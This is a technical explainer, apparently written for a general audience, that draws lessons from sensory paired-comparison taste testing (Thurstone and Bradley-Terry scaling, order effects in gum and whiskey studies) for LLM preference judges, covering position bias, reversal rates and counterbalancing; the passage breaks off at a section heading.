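# Lessons from sensory paired-comparison testing for designing reliable AI preference judges

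## How paired comparisons become measurements and training labels

Paired comparison is a measurement method in which a judge examines two items and says which has more of some quality or which is better. Psychologists developed a mathematical theory of the method in the 1920s, and food companies use it to choose between recipes. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, now also rely on it, collecting judgments about pairs of responses and training a model to write more like the winners. People supply some of those judgments, and LLM judges supply many others. An LLM judge is a language model, together with its prompt and settings, used to pick the better of two responses.

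In a worked example from ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), a drinks manufacturer wants to know whether consumers like a cheaper, sweeter chocolate flavouring for a milk-alternative drink better than the current one. The analyst recruits at least 94 people who already use such products and gives each of them two cups labelled only with random three-digit codes. Half of them taste the new flavouring first, and half the current one. Each assessor (a person who judges samples in a sensory test) must name the cup they prefer, or pick one at random if they have no preference.

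In a single call to an LLM judge, a script sends the model a user's question, two responses labelled A and B, and an instruction to output the letter of the better response. If the model returns "B", the script stores that letter, called a preference label, with the question and both responses.

| | Taste test | LLM-judge call |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Two flavourings in the same drink | Two responses to the same question |
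| Judge | One consumer | One model with its prompt and settings |
| Question | Which do you prefer? | Which response is better? |
| Order | New or current flavouring first | Response A or response B first |
| Datum | The winning cup | The winning response |

Both are forced choices, so the judge must name one of the two items. Testers and developers can also allow ties, which changes the analysis. A single answer doesn't show how much better the winner was.

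### Difference tests and preference tests

Sensory scientists use paired comparisons to ask two different kinds of question. One kind, such as "Which is sweeter?", belongs to the directional difference test, which is covered by the international standard ISO 5495 (ISO, 2005). The test shows whether assessors perceive a difference in a named attribute and, if so, which sample they perceive as having more of it. This kind of question can have a right answer. In an example from ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Directional Difference Test* (2016), the researcher wants to confirm that the sample with more sugar is sweeter, so the researcher knows the expected answer beforehand and can count how many assessors give it. ISO recommends the test for selecting, training and monitoring assessors for the same reason.

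The question "Which do you prefer?" has no correct answer. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025) describes preference as "not an intrinsic attribute of the product" and warns that the result always depends on the population the tester sampled. An assessor who prefers the cheaper chocolate has made no mistake, even if everyone else prefers the other.

Difference tests and preference tests call for different panels. Difference tests can use trained tasters, since training makes them better at detecting differences. The 2012 edition of ASTM International's preference standard excludes trained tasters because they no longer represent the people who will buy the drink. *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* (Sipos, Galambosi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces similar guidance for ranking tests, which calls for preferably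 12 to 15 trained assessors to rank a descriptive attribute, but at least 60 consumers per consumer group to rank liking. Usage is looser than the standards suggest, and the same paper describes ISO 5495 as a method for preferences as well as intensities.

An LLM judge may be doing either job, depending on the prompt. When it compares two answers to an arithmetic problem for correctness, and one of them is wrong, it is in the position of the assessor with the sugar solution. A developer can score it against an answer key. (If both answers are right, or both wrong, the forced choice is a guess or turns on something other than correctness.)

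Helpfulness is harder to classify. ASTM International considers the directional test inappropriate for characteristics that testers cannot easily specify or that assessors do not commonly understand, and helpfulness fits that description well, since a response that helps a beginner may bore an expert. Asking which response is more helpful therefore looks like a preference question, but the LLM judge is not a consumer, because it has no use for a recipe or a tax explanation. The most sensible reading is that the judge is predicting what some group of users would choose, much as an expert taster might guess how a product will sell. On that reading, the right answer is the share of those users who would pick response A, and the developer has to name the group and ask a sample of it to find out. Without that step, a helpfulness label records only which response one model favors under one prompt.

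Many judge prompts also call for a single verdict on accuracy, depth, relevance and tone together, so the developer cannot tell which quality decided it. ASTM International tells sensory testers to ask the assessor only one question, because the first answer may bias the next, and to run separate tests for anything else they want to know.

### From choices to distances

A hundred forced choices between two items give a win rate. To place several items on a single scale using their win rates, the analyst needs a theory of why judges make inconsistent choices.

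Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began from the observation that one person, comparing the same two items on different occasions, does not always choose the same one. He concluded that the impression an item makes must fluctuate. On each occasion the observer has one impression of each item, and the stronger impression wins. Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions of any one item follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. His general law reads

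S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the average impressions of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of those impressions, and r is the correlation between impressions of item 1 and impressions of item 2. x₁₂ is the normal deviate that corresponds to item 1's win rate. It is zero when the win rate is 50%, positive when the rate is higher, and negative when it is lower.

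The law has too many unknowns for everyday use, so Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, has become the standard. It sets r to zero and gives every item the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The law then reduces to S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂. Thurstone thought this good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and gave scales of handwriting and English composition as examples, so scoring prose by paired comparison is about as old as the theory.

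Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, spell out the same result from the other end. Suppose the impressions of A and B both have standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal, and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ². A wins whenever that difference is above zero. Write δ for the distance between the two averages in units of σ, and the win rate becomes

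P(A beats B) = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Sensory scientists call δ the sensitivity, and its estimate d′ ("d-prime"). Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives this formula for the two-alternative forced-choice test. He adds a detail that matches the distinction between the two kinds of question: in a difference test δ cannot fall below zero, since guessing is the worst an assessor can do, whereas in a preference test it can take either sign.

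Suppose A wins 76 comparisons out of 100. The normal deviate for 0.76 is 0.706, and multiplying it by √2 gives δ ≈ 1.0. Bi and Kuesten work through this case in the *Supplementary Materials* to *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2025) and get 0.9989 with a variance of 0.0377. The standard error is therefore about 0.19, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. Bi and Kuesten class values between 0.5 and 1.0 as slight differences and those between 1.0 and 2.0 as moderate ones, so 100 comparisons are not enough to tell whether this difference is slight or moderate.

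The other standard model uses a different curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) recounts. Food testing was familiar ground to Bradley. Bradley, in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, wrote as a member of the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station. In the Bradley-Terry model each item has a score s, and the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that one item beats the other:

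ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s_A − s_B

or, equivalently, P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). A 76% win rate gives ln(0.76/0.24) ≈ 1.15. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, presents both models as one formula, P = F(difference in worth), with a normal curve for F in Thurstone's version and a logistic curve in Bradley and Terry's.

| Win rate | Thurstone δ | Bradley-Terry log-odds |
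|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 |

Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's use different units but make nearly the same predictions. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C at the same rate, the distances add up, and A should beat C in 92% of comparisons under Thurstone's model and 91% under Bradley and Terry's. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk regard the choice between the models as a matter of taste.

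Neither scale has a zero, so a response can rank highest and still be bad. Cattelan points out that two people can make identical choices although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Distances on the scale are also in units of the judge's own noise, so a careful judge and a careless one will place the same two responses at different distances. When many people each judge once, a δ of 1.0 may mean that everyone wavers, or that 76% firmly prefer A and 24% firmly prefer B. Thurstone recognized this problem and was willing to extend his law to groups as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the items.

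### From labels to training

A reward model is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually fit it to preference labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. For each label, the training program computes the winner's score r_w and the loser's score r_l and then a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln[1/(1 + e^−(r_w − r_l))]

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.27 if the winner's score is 1.15 higher than the loser's, and rises to 1.43 if the winner's score is 1.15 lower. If A wins 76% of the labels for a pair, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by 1.15. A well-fitted reward model therefore reproduces the judge's log-odds, regardless of what produced them.

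In the chocolate study, about a hundred people judge one pair, whereas a typical label set has thousands of pairs, often with one judgment each, so the win rate of any single pair is unknown. The reward model therefore has to pool pairs that share features, and it learns to give higher scores to responses with the features that go with winning.

The kind of error a judge makes matters more than the amount. If an LLM judge randomly reverses one label in ten, a true win rate of 76% appears as about 71% and the gap between the fitted scores shrinks from 1.15 to 0.89, but the better response still scores higher. If users are indifferent between a plain answer and a padded one but the judge picks the padded one 60% of the time, the best-fitting score for the padded answer is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Position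 bias, a judge's tendency to favour the response in a particular place in the prompt, can have the same effect if one kind of response tends to occupy that place.

The developer next trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting version. The ideal solution to that problem has a known form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

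where r is the response's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Small gaps in score can grow a great deal here. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the false advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the plain one by e^4.05, or about 58. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, so the figure is an upper-end illustration, but it gives an idea of how a 60:40 leaning in the labels can become a habit in the chatbot.

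Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the loss above but computes each score r from the chatbot's own probabilities, as β · ln(new probability / old probability) of that response. With ample data, the optimum is the same as with a reward model, and so is the factor of 58. Skipping the reward model removes one source of approximation error but does not correct for a biased judge.

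### How an LLM judge differs from an assessor

Some rules of sensory testing exist because human assessors have bodies, so not all of them apply to AI judges, even though both produce data of the same form. Sipos and colleagues list allergy, aversion, fatigue, adaptation and general health among the assessor conditions that a test designer must consider. A language model has no taste receptors that adapt to sugar and no aftertaste to rinse away. If its judgments drift over a long series, the cause must be something else, such as the text that has accumulated in its prompt.

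Unlike a human assessor, an AI judge can assess each pair with no memory of earlier ones. ASTM International advises testers to generally present only one pair of samples, so that one set does not bias the next, and to prevent contact between assessors until all have finished. A developer who sends each pair in a separate call with no history gets both safeguards at no extra cost.

Detecting a weak preference takes many judgments. According to ASTM International's tables, a one-sided test needs 158 assessors to detect a 60:40 split and 620 to detect a 55:45 split, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the preference. Few food companies would want to recruit 620 people to compare one pair of samples, but 620 calls to an LLM judge are a minor expense. Designs that would exhaust a human panel, such as showing every pair in both orders, also become routine with an LLM judge.

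Unlike a panel of 620 consumers, 620 calls to one model measure a single judge very precisely and give no information about how users differ from it or from each other. Thurstone's scale also depends on variation between repeated judgments, which these calls may not supply. If the developer turns off the randomness in the model's output, repeated calls on the same prompt return nearly the same answer, and the win rate goes to 0% or 100%. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk show that unanimous answers make the estimated distance infinite, which they call "definitely an incorrect estimate". Human panels run into this problem mainly when a difference is obvious or the panel is small. With an LLM judge, it can happen even when two responses are almost equal in quality, so the variation that the scaling models need has to come from changes in the prompt, from other judges, or from pooling many different pairs.

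## Order effects in taste tests and in LLM judges

Thurstone's law has no term for presentation order. If the law were complete, swapping two samples would not change their win rates. But in 1860 Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), reported that when he lifted one weight after another and judged which was heavier, the order of lifting biased his answers in one direction even when the weights were equal. Psychologists call this the time-order error. In a preference test it becomes an order effect, a systematic advantage for the item presented first or second. The position bias of LLM judges is also an order effect.

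A tester cannot detect an order effect from a single answer, so they have to put each item first equally often and count how often the first item wins. If order makes no difference, the first item should win about half the time.

### Ten chewing gums

Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, measured the effect on an unusually large scale. He analysed a 1989 commercial study of 8,000 gum users aged 12 to 55, recruited in ten American shopping malls. Each participant chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank a glass of water, waited six minutes and chewed a second gum for another 12. Participants then answered 16 questions comparing the two. The first question, which gum they liked better overall, was a forced choice. On the other 15, the researchers accepted "no preference" from anyone who volunteered it. The study covered 18 pairs made from ten gums, and each gum came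 first as often as second.

Overall, 60.8% of the 8,000 participants preferred the gum they had tried first, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the advantage of being tried first was 0.44 in log-odds, slightly more than the gap between two products that split consumers 60:40.

Half the participants chewed unbranded gum and half saw the brand on the wrapper. The gum chewed first won 63.4% of the blind comparisons and 58.2% of the branded ones. Hunt suggests that a familiar brand may help people make sense of what they taste, in which case branding improves the test. Alternatively, people who can't tell two gums apart may fall back on their opinion of the brand, in which case branding only replaces one irrelevant influence with another. The results don't show which explanation is right. Hunt had also expected less bias from women, who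 do better than men on some tests of taste and smell, but women chose the first gum more often than men did (62.6% against 58.1%).

The other questions gave very different results:

| Question | Chose the first gum | Correlation with overall liking |
|---|---|---|
| Better aroma | 64.1% | not reported |
| Liked better overall | 60.8% | – |
| Cooled mouth more | 60.7% | 0.63 |
| Made mouth feel fresher | 60.5% | 0.74 |
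| Longer-lasting taste | 60.4% | 0.72 |
| Stronger flavour | 55.8% | 0.50 |
| Softer | 54.0% | 0.27 |
| Sweeter | 53.8% | 0.35 |
| Sticks more to teeth | 44.5% | 0.23 |

Hunt had predicted that questions about sensations would show less bias than questions about liking. Some did, but questions about cooling, freshness and lasting taste were about as biased as those about overall liking. He noticed that more of these three qualities is nearly always better in a chewing gum, whereas a gum can easily be too sweet, too soft or too strong. He therefore proposed distinguishing evaluative from non-evaluative questions instead.

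He made that distinction after seeing the results, and another explanation is possible. Everyone answered the overall question first, so people may have favored the gum they had just chosen on the other questions too. Stickiness fits this explanation, since it is a fault and participants attributed it more often to the second gum (although 47% expressed no preference). Aroma fits less well because its bias was larger than that of overall liking, which spillover from the first answer would not produce by itself.

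### When the first sample loses

Not all the earlier studies that Hunt reviews found a preference for the first sample. Penny and two colleagues (1972) examined 463 paired comparisons of foods, household products and toiletries. The first product led by at least two percentage points in 145 tests and the second in 165, and the other 153 showed no difference. The researchers didn't report sample sizes, and in a test with 200 people a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

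The even split probably combines two opposite tendencies, one for foods and one for other goods. In the 247 food tests, the second product led almost twice as often as the first (115 against 60). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 216 tests of other goods, in which the first product led more often (85 against 50). Chance would rarely produce either imbalance. The food result is also the opposite of Hunt's result with chewing gums, which is a good reason not to assume the direction of an order effect in advance.

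Other studies found an advantage for the first sample. Berdy (1969) reported that two-thirds of respondents in six tests of cakes and breakfast cereal chose the product they tried first. Greenberg (1963) compared two kinds of matzo, and each won among the people who tasted it first. Day (1969), however, found no order effect in 15 tests covering every pair of six experimental foods.

Day had chosen foods that differed widely, and he suspected that order matters mainly when people struggle to tell the samples apart. He tested this with one pair of obviously different products and one pair of identical samples. People showed no order effect with the different products and a statistically insignificant one with the identical samples. But only 85 people took each test, so an order effect weaker than about a 62:38 split would have gone undetected.

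Mitchell (1956) tested four pairs of whiskey samples, ranging from identical to very different. He ranked the pairs by how well people could tell the two samples apart, not by which they preferred. The bias toward the whiskey tasted first grew as the samples became more alike. It was not significant for the most different pair and highly significant for the identical pair.

This pattern could appear even if similarity does not strengthen the influence of order. Suppose that going first always adds 0.44 to a product's log-odds of winning. Between two equal products, the first wins 60.8% of the time. If one product is good enough to win 90% of comparisons without any order effect, the first-tried product wins only 54% of the time, averaged over both orders, because most people pick the better product in either order. In a small study, 54% would be hard to distinguish from 50%.

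### Perception or habit

Mitchell's own explanation was physiological. He thought the first whiskey leaves a "neurological trace" which the second reinforces, so the second tastes more intense and therefore less pleasant. When half of his participants drank an extra whiskey before the test pair, the order effect disappeared in that group, as he expected. Hunt points out that after a warm-up drink, the first test sample follows one whiskey but the second follows two, so the second should still taste stronger and less pleasant unless the unpleasantness has an upper limit.

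Research on simpler sensations supports the idea that order can alter perception. The psychologist Hellstrom found that time-order errors in judging the duration of tones hardly depended on how listeners made or reported their judgments, and concluded that the errors most probably arise in perception. He cites a similar result for lifted weights. Neither task involves preference, however, and a person may perceive two samples accurately and still choose between them by habit.

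The cause of the order bias remains unknown, since Hunt's data show only which conditions accompany it. Day suggested that the novelty of the first product sways people who cannot find another reason to choose. Hunt wondered whether some participants assume that the experimenter favours whatever comes first. Neither idea explains why participants in Penny and colleagues' food tests tended to choose the second product.

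### What balancing achieves

Testers can balance out an order effect, even one they don't understand, by having half the assessors try each product first. Suppose two gums are equally good and 60.8% of people choose whichever they try first. If 70% of the assessors try gum A first, A would get 54.3% of the votes on average. If half of them try A first, it would get 50%.

Balancing the serving order prevents it from favouring either product, but some votes still reflect order rather than preference. Suppose 22% of assessors always choose the first sample and 76% of the rest prefer A. In a balanced test, A gets about 70% of the votes. The tester identifies the right winner but underestimates its lead, and needs roughly 60% more assessors to detect the preference with the same confidence than if everyone chose by preference.

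In Hunt's study each person tried only one order, so nobody could tell which people would have chosen differently in the other order. With an LLM judge, a developer can counterbalance within a pair by showing the same two responses in both orders, in separate calls. The developer accepts the verdict if both calls produce the same winner, and otherwise usually records a tie or half a win for each response. The reversal rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes with the order.

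Random ordering needs only one call per pair. Over many pairs it keeps either kind of response from benefiting systematically, but the developer can't see which labels depended on the order. Fixed ordering is worse. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, using four judges and both orders. In that comparison, the response in the first position gained 8.6 percentage points on average, and an evaluation with unbalanced order would carry a bias 1.23 times the median difference it was meant to detect. The advantage varied considerably between systems and reached 25 points, so subtracting the average from every result would not correct an unbalanced test.

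### Three measures of a judge's consistency

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The responses answered questions from MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. The study uses three measures:

- Repetition stability is the share of identical calls that return the judge's most common answer. It shows how much the verdict varies when nothing in the prompt changes.
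- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If the judge cannot declare ties, it equals one minus the reversal rate.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 (the judge always picks the first response) to +1 (it always picks the second).

The published formula for preference fairness simplifies to the number of pairs reversed toward the second response, minus the number reversed toward the first, divided by the total number of pairs. If a judge reverses on 20 of 100 pairs, 15 toward the second response and 5 toward the first, its score is (15 − 5)/100 = +0.10. A score of zero can come from a judge that never reverses or from one that reverses equally often in both directions.

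| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | +0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | +0.01 | 76% | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | +0.23 | 84% | +0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | +0.18 | 23% | +0.75 |

All six judges had a repetition stability of at least 0.87 on both benchmarks, so most of their inconsistency came from swapping the responses and not from random variation between calls. Claude 3 Haiku was the extreme case, changing its verdict after the swap on 77% of DevBench pairs, nearly always in favor of whichever response came second. The direction of the bias could also change with the task, as it did for GPT-4. This variation, like the results of Penny and colleagues' food and household tests, is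 a reason not to correct a judge for a bias measured elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues also report that consistency falls as the two responses become closer in quality, much as Mitchell found with whiskey. However, they measure quality from the same verdicts they use to measure consistency. They count each reversal as half a win for both responses, so a judge that reversed on every pair would make any two chatbots look equally good. A chatbot can reach an 80% win rate only if the judge is consistent on at least 60% of pairs. Some of the correlation is therefore built into the calculation. Mitchell avoided this problem by measuring similarity separately.

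### Separating order from noise

Some reversals would occur without any order effect. Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability p, independently in each order. Its two verdicts disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round:

reversal rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.76 this gives 36%. The maximum is 50%, at p = 0.5, where the judge chooses at random. Mixing easy and hard pairs doesn't raise this maximum, because the average of rates that are each 50% or lower cannot exceed 50%.

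In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models as judges on 194 prompts. Each judge compared every pairing of responses from four model families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. These models date from 2024, so the figures do not describe the best judges of 2026.

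A judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q behaves differently from a noisy one. It reverses whenever it picks the same position twice:

reversal rate = q² + (1 − q)²

This is above 50% for any q other than 0.5. Awuni and colleagues calculate that Gemma's rate corresponds to q ≈ 0.88 and Yi's to q ≈ 0.63. Gemma's rate is far too high to be noise. Yi's result is less certain because its rate is only slightly above 50% and the judges could also declare ties, which the two-way formula leaves out.

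Llama and Qwen stayed below 50%, and the paper concludes that their reversal rates alone can't distinguish noise from a mild order effect. Another figure in the paper can. Let F be the share of pairs in which a judge picks the first-shown response both times, and S the share in which it picks the second-shown response both times. Leaving ties aside, every other pair adds one win for each position, so

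share of verdicts for the first position = ½ + (F − S)/2

If reversals came only from noise, F and S would be equal and judges would choose the first position 50% of the time. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose it 77.8% of the time, so F − S was about 56 percentage points, as large as the entire reversal rate. Almost none of the reversals by any of the four judges can have favored the second response, so Llama's and Qwen's must also have been mostly order effects.

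The formula also allows a rough comparison with taste tests, since Hunt's 60.8% corresponds to F − S ≈ 22 points. If participants had compared their two gums in both orders and behaved the same way each time, at least a fifth of them would have changed their answer.

Even when swapping the order rarely changes a judge's verdict, the changes can reveal a bias if most of them favor the same position. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on SummEval, a collection of news article summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for one. For GPT-4o-mini, the counts were 273 and 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most balanced, with 68 and 38. The study calls its position dependence negligible, but even that difference would rarely occur by chance.

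Order can still affect a judge's verdicts even if it picks the first and second responses equally often, because the effect may favour the first response on some pairs and the second on others. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports an order effect that depended on content. Its judges changed their verdicts with the order when only one response displayed citations, but they always declared a tie in a control with identical plain responses.

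Awuni and colleagues explain that counterbalancing has drawbacks. When a judge's choice reverses with the order of the responses, scoring the pair as half a win for each cancels pure position-following but also erases any real preference on that pair. Discarding reversed pairs can leave agreement that is due to chance. A judge that ignored content and picked the first response 88% of the time would still choose the same winner in both orders on 21% of pairs, and those winners would be random. Agreement between the two orders is therefore stronger evidence of a real preference when the judge seldom reverses.

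### Newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports far lower reversal rates for recent models. They tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured reversals for 17 of them on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs with objectively correct answers. The average reversal rate was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed their verdicts on less than 4% of pairs in each set.

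The harder benchmark affected the judges differently. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly. These two also agreed most closely with the correct answers on JudgeBench. The effect of difficulty seems to depend on the judge's ability, which is close to what Day proposed for people who can't tell two foods apart.

Recent judges do much worse when the two responses are nearly the same. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, inserted an advertisement at four different places in each of 258 chatbot answers, and asked eight LLM judges to compare the versions. The text of each pair was almost identical except for the location of the ad. Three of the judges also appear in Norman and colleagues' study:

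| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Ad placement, ad labelled | Ad placement, ad unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 2% | 28% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 2% | 24% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 11% | 13% | 23% |

The figures are reversal rates. Those for ad placement are for overall preference and include the few cases in which a tie became a win or a win became a tie. The prompts and subjects differ between the studies, so similarity may not explain the whole increase. Still, these figures support Mitchell's pattern better than Shi and colleagues' correlation does, because the experimenters made the responses similar rather than inferring their similarity from the verdicts. A developer who measures a judge's reversal rate on easy pairs and then uses that judge to compare two versions of the same chatbot may be badly misled.

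Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first version in only 35% to 37% of its verdicts on overall preference, so most of its reversals favored the second. GPT-5.4 chose the first version 49% of the time, and its reversals favored each position about equally. The human annotators chose the left-hand version in 51% of their decisions. They may have shown so little bias because, unlike Hunt's gum chewers, they could look back and forth between the two items.

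Repeating the same call to a judge does not replace swapping the order of the answers, because a judge can give consistent results across repeats and still change its preference when the order changes. In Norman and colleagues' study, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, yet swapping the answers reversed its preference on 19% of pairs there and 37% on JudgeBench. The study limited or switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so a judge that reasons at length before answering could behave differently.

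Swapping the order of two options may change individual labels without changing which option does better on average. *AgentLens* (2026) reversed the sides in two comparisons of AI coding agents, one between closely matched agents and one between Claude Opus and the weaker Claude Haiku. The difference between the agents kept the same direction on all five metrics. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two agents, but less so for a developer collecting preference labels, who uses the individual verdicts.

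### Do narrower questions help?

If a judge struggles to weigh accuracy, tone and depth together, asking about one of them at a time might reduce the order effect. Hunt's results were discouraging for evaluative questions and somewhat better for neutral ones such as sweetness. The study by Ai and colleagues allows a similar test of LLM judges because it asked each judge six questions about the same pairs, one per prompt. The table gives the average reversal rate of the eight judges.

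| Question | Ad labelled | Ad unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Which ad is easier to notice? | 22.0% | 27.5% |
| Which version is better overall? | 25.3% | 32.9% |
| Which reads more smoothly? | 26.4% | 34.1% |
| Which is more trustworthy? | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Which better preserves the usefulness of the answer? | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Which ad would you be more likely to click? | 41.7% | 43.8% |

Narrow evaluative questions were no more stable than overall preference. The neutral question about visibility had the lowest average reversal rate, which fits Hunt's distinction, but the improvement was only three to five percentage points and did not hold for every judge. With labelled ads, for example, GPT-5.4 reversed more often on visibility (18%) than on overall preference (13%).

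Low reversal rates on the usefulness question can be misleading, because several judges answered it mostly with ties, and a judge that declares a tie in both orders counts as consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed on only 12% of the unlabelled pairs for this question, but it called 91% of them ties. The question about clicking gave the worst results even though it was specific, perhaps because a language model has to predict its own behaviour in a situation it never faces.

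Judging code by separate criteria does not remove order effects either. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a judge compared two programs on many criteria, and the program shown first won 44.4% of the verdicts, against 31.5% for the second. The method then discards criterion verdicts that change when the programs swap places. This removed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts (the paper's totals do not quite agree) and brought the results closer to human preferences. The improvement came from checking both orders, while splitting the question let the developer drop one unreliable criterion and keep the rest of the comparison.

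When a prompt asks several narrow questions, the developer also has to control their order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had LLM judges score stories and summaries on four or six criteria at once, and varied the order in which the prompt listed the criteria. The order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests, and shifted a criterion's average by as much as 0.80 points. The judges scored single texts rather than comparing pairs, but the results support ASTM International's rule of asking an assessor only one question. Applying that rule to an LLM judge requires a separate call for each criterion, or two calls per criterion if the developer also swaps the responses.

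## Separating the order effect from quality

Balancing the order keeps either response from benefiting from its position, but it understates the winner's lead and doesn't show how much order matters. To measure order and quality separately, the analyst needs a model with a term for each.

### A term for order

In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added an order term to the Bradley-Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain it with taste tests and with home advantage in sport. Each item has a strength π, and a parameter γ multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first:

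P(i beats j when i comes first) = γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j)

Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition. With s = ln π and b = ln γ, the log-odds that i beats j are

s_i − s_j + b when i comes first

s_i − s_j − b when i comes second

A positive b favours the first item, and a negative b favours the second. Since b has the same units as the scores, b = 1 helps the first item as much as a quality lead of 1 would. Thurstone's model can include a similar term, because Cattelan's general formula uses only the difference in worth between the two items, and the analyst can add b to that difference.

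Swapping the pair isolates b. Adding the two expressions cancels b, and subtracting the second from the first cancels the quality gap:

quality gap = ½ (log-odds when first + log-odds when second)

b = ½ (log-odds when first − log-odds when second)

Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.4 and b is 1. When A comes first, its log-odds are 1.4 and it wins 80.2% of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are −0.6 and it wins 35.4% of the time. An analyst who knows only these two percentages can convert them back to log-odds and recover the quality gap as (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4 and b as (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1.

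Averaging the percentages instead understates A's advantage. In a balanced test, A would win 57.8% of comparisons, whereas a judge without an order effect would choose A 59.9% of the time. In log-odds, 57.8% corresponds to a gap of 0.32 rather than 0.4. The average is too low because the logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so going second lowers A's win rate by 24 points, while going first raises it by only 20.

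### The right winner by too small a margin

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the averaged win rate moves closer to 50% whenever b is not zero and the two items differ in quality. The averaged rate stays on the correct side of 50%. Random order has the same effect over many comparisons.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the shrinkage when two responses are nearly equal. Let D be the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first response, minus the share on which it picks the second. Averaging over the two orders then multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D². With b = 1, D is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79. Hunt's gum chewers, who chose the first gum 60.8% of the time, would have a factor of about 0.95, so averaging would do little harm. For a judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time, averaging leaves only 36%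 of the log-odds.

Unbalanced order causes a larger error. In a calculation by Liu and colleagues with b = 1, the better response comes first in only 40% of comparisons. A model without an order term then estimates the judge's sensitivity to quality at 53% of its true value.

Counterbalancing cancels the direction of a position bias, but the bias can still pull win rates toward 50%. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes a future update should improve, and notes that position "cancels out of every reported number by construction". However, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice after a swap on nearly half of the decisive pairs, while the other two models seldom did. If order caused most of those changes, Sonnet's and Qwen's win rates are too close to 50%, and both models have too little influence on the study's four-model averages.

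### Similar items and a constant b

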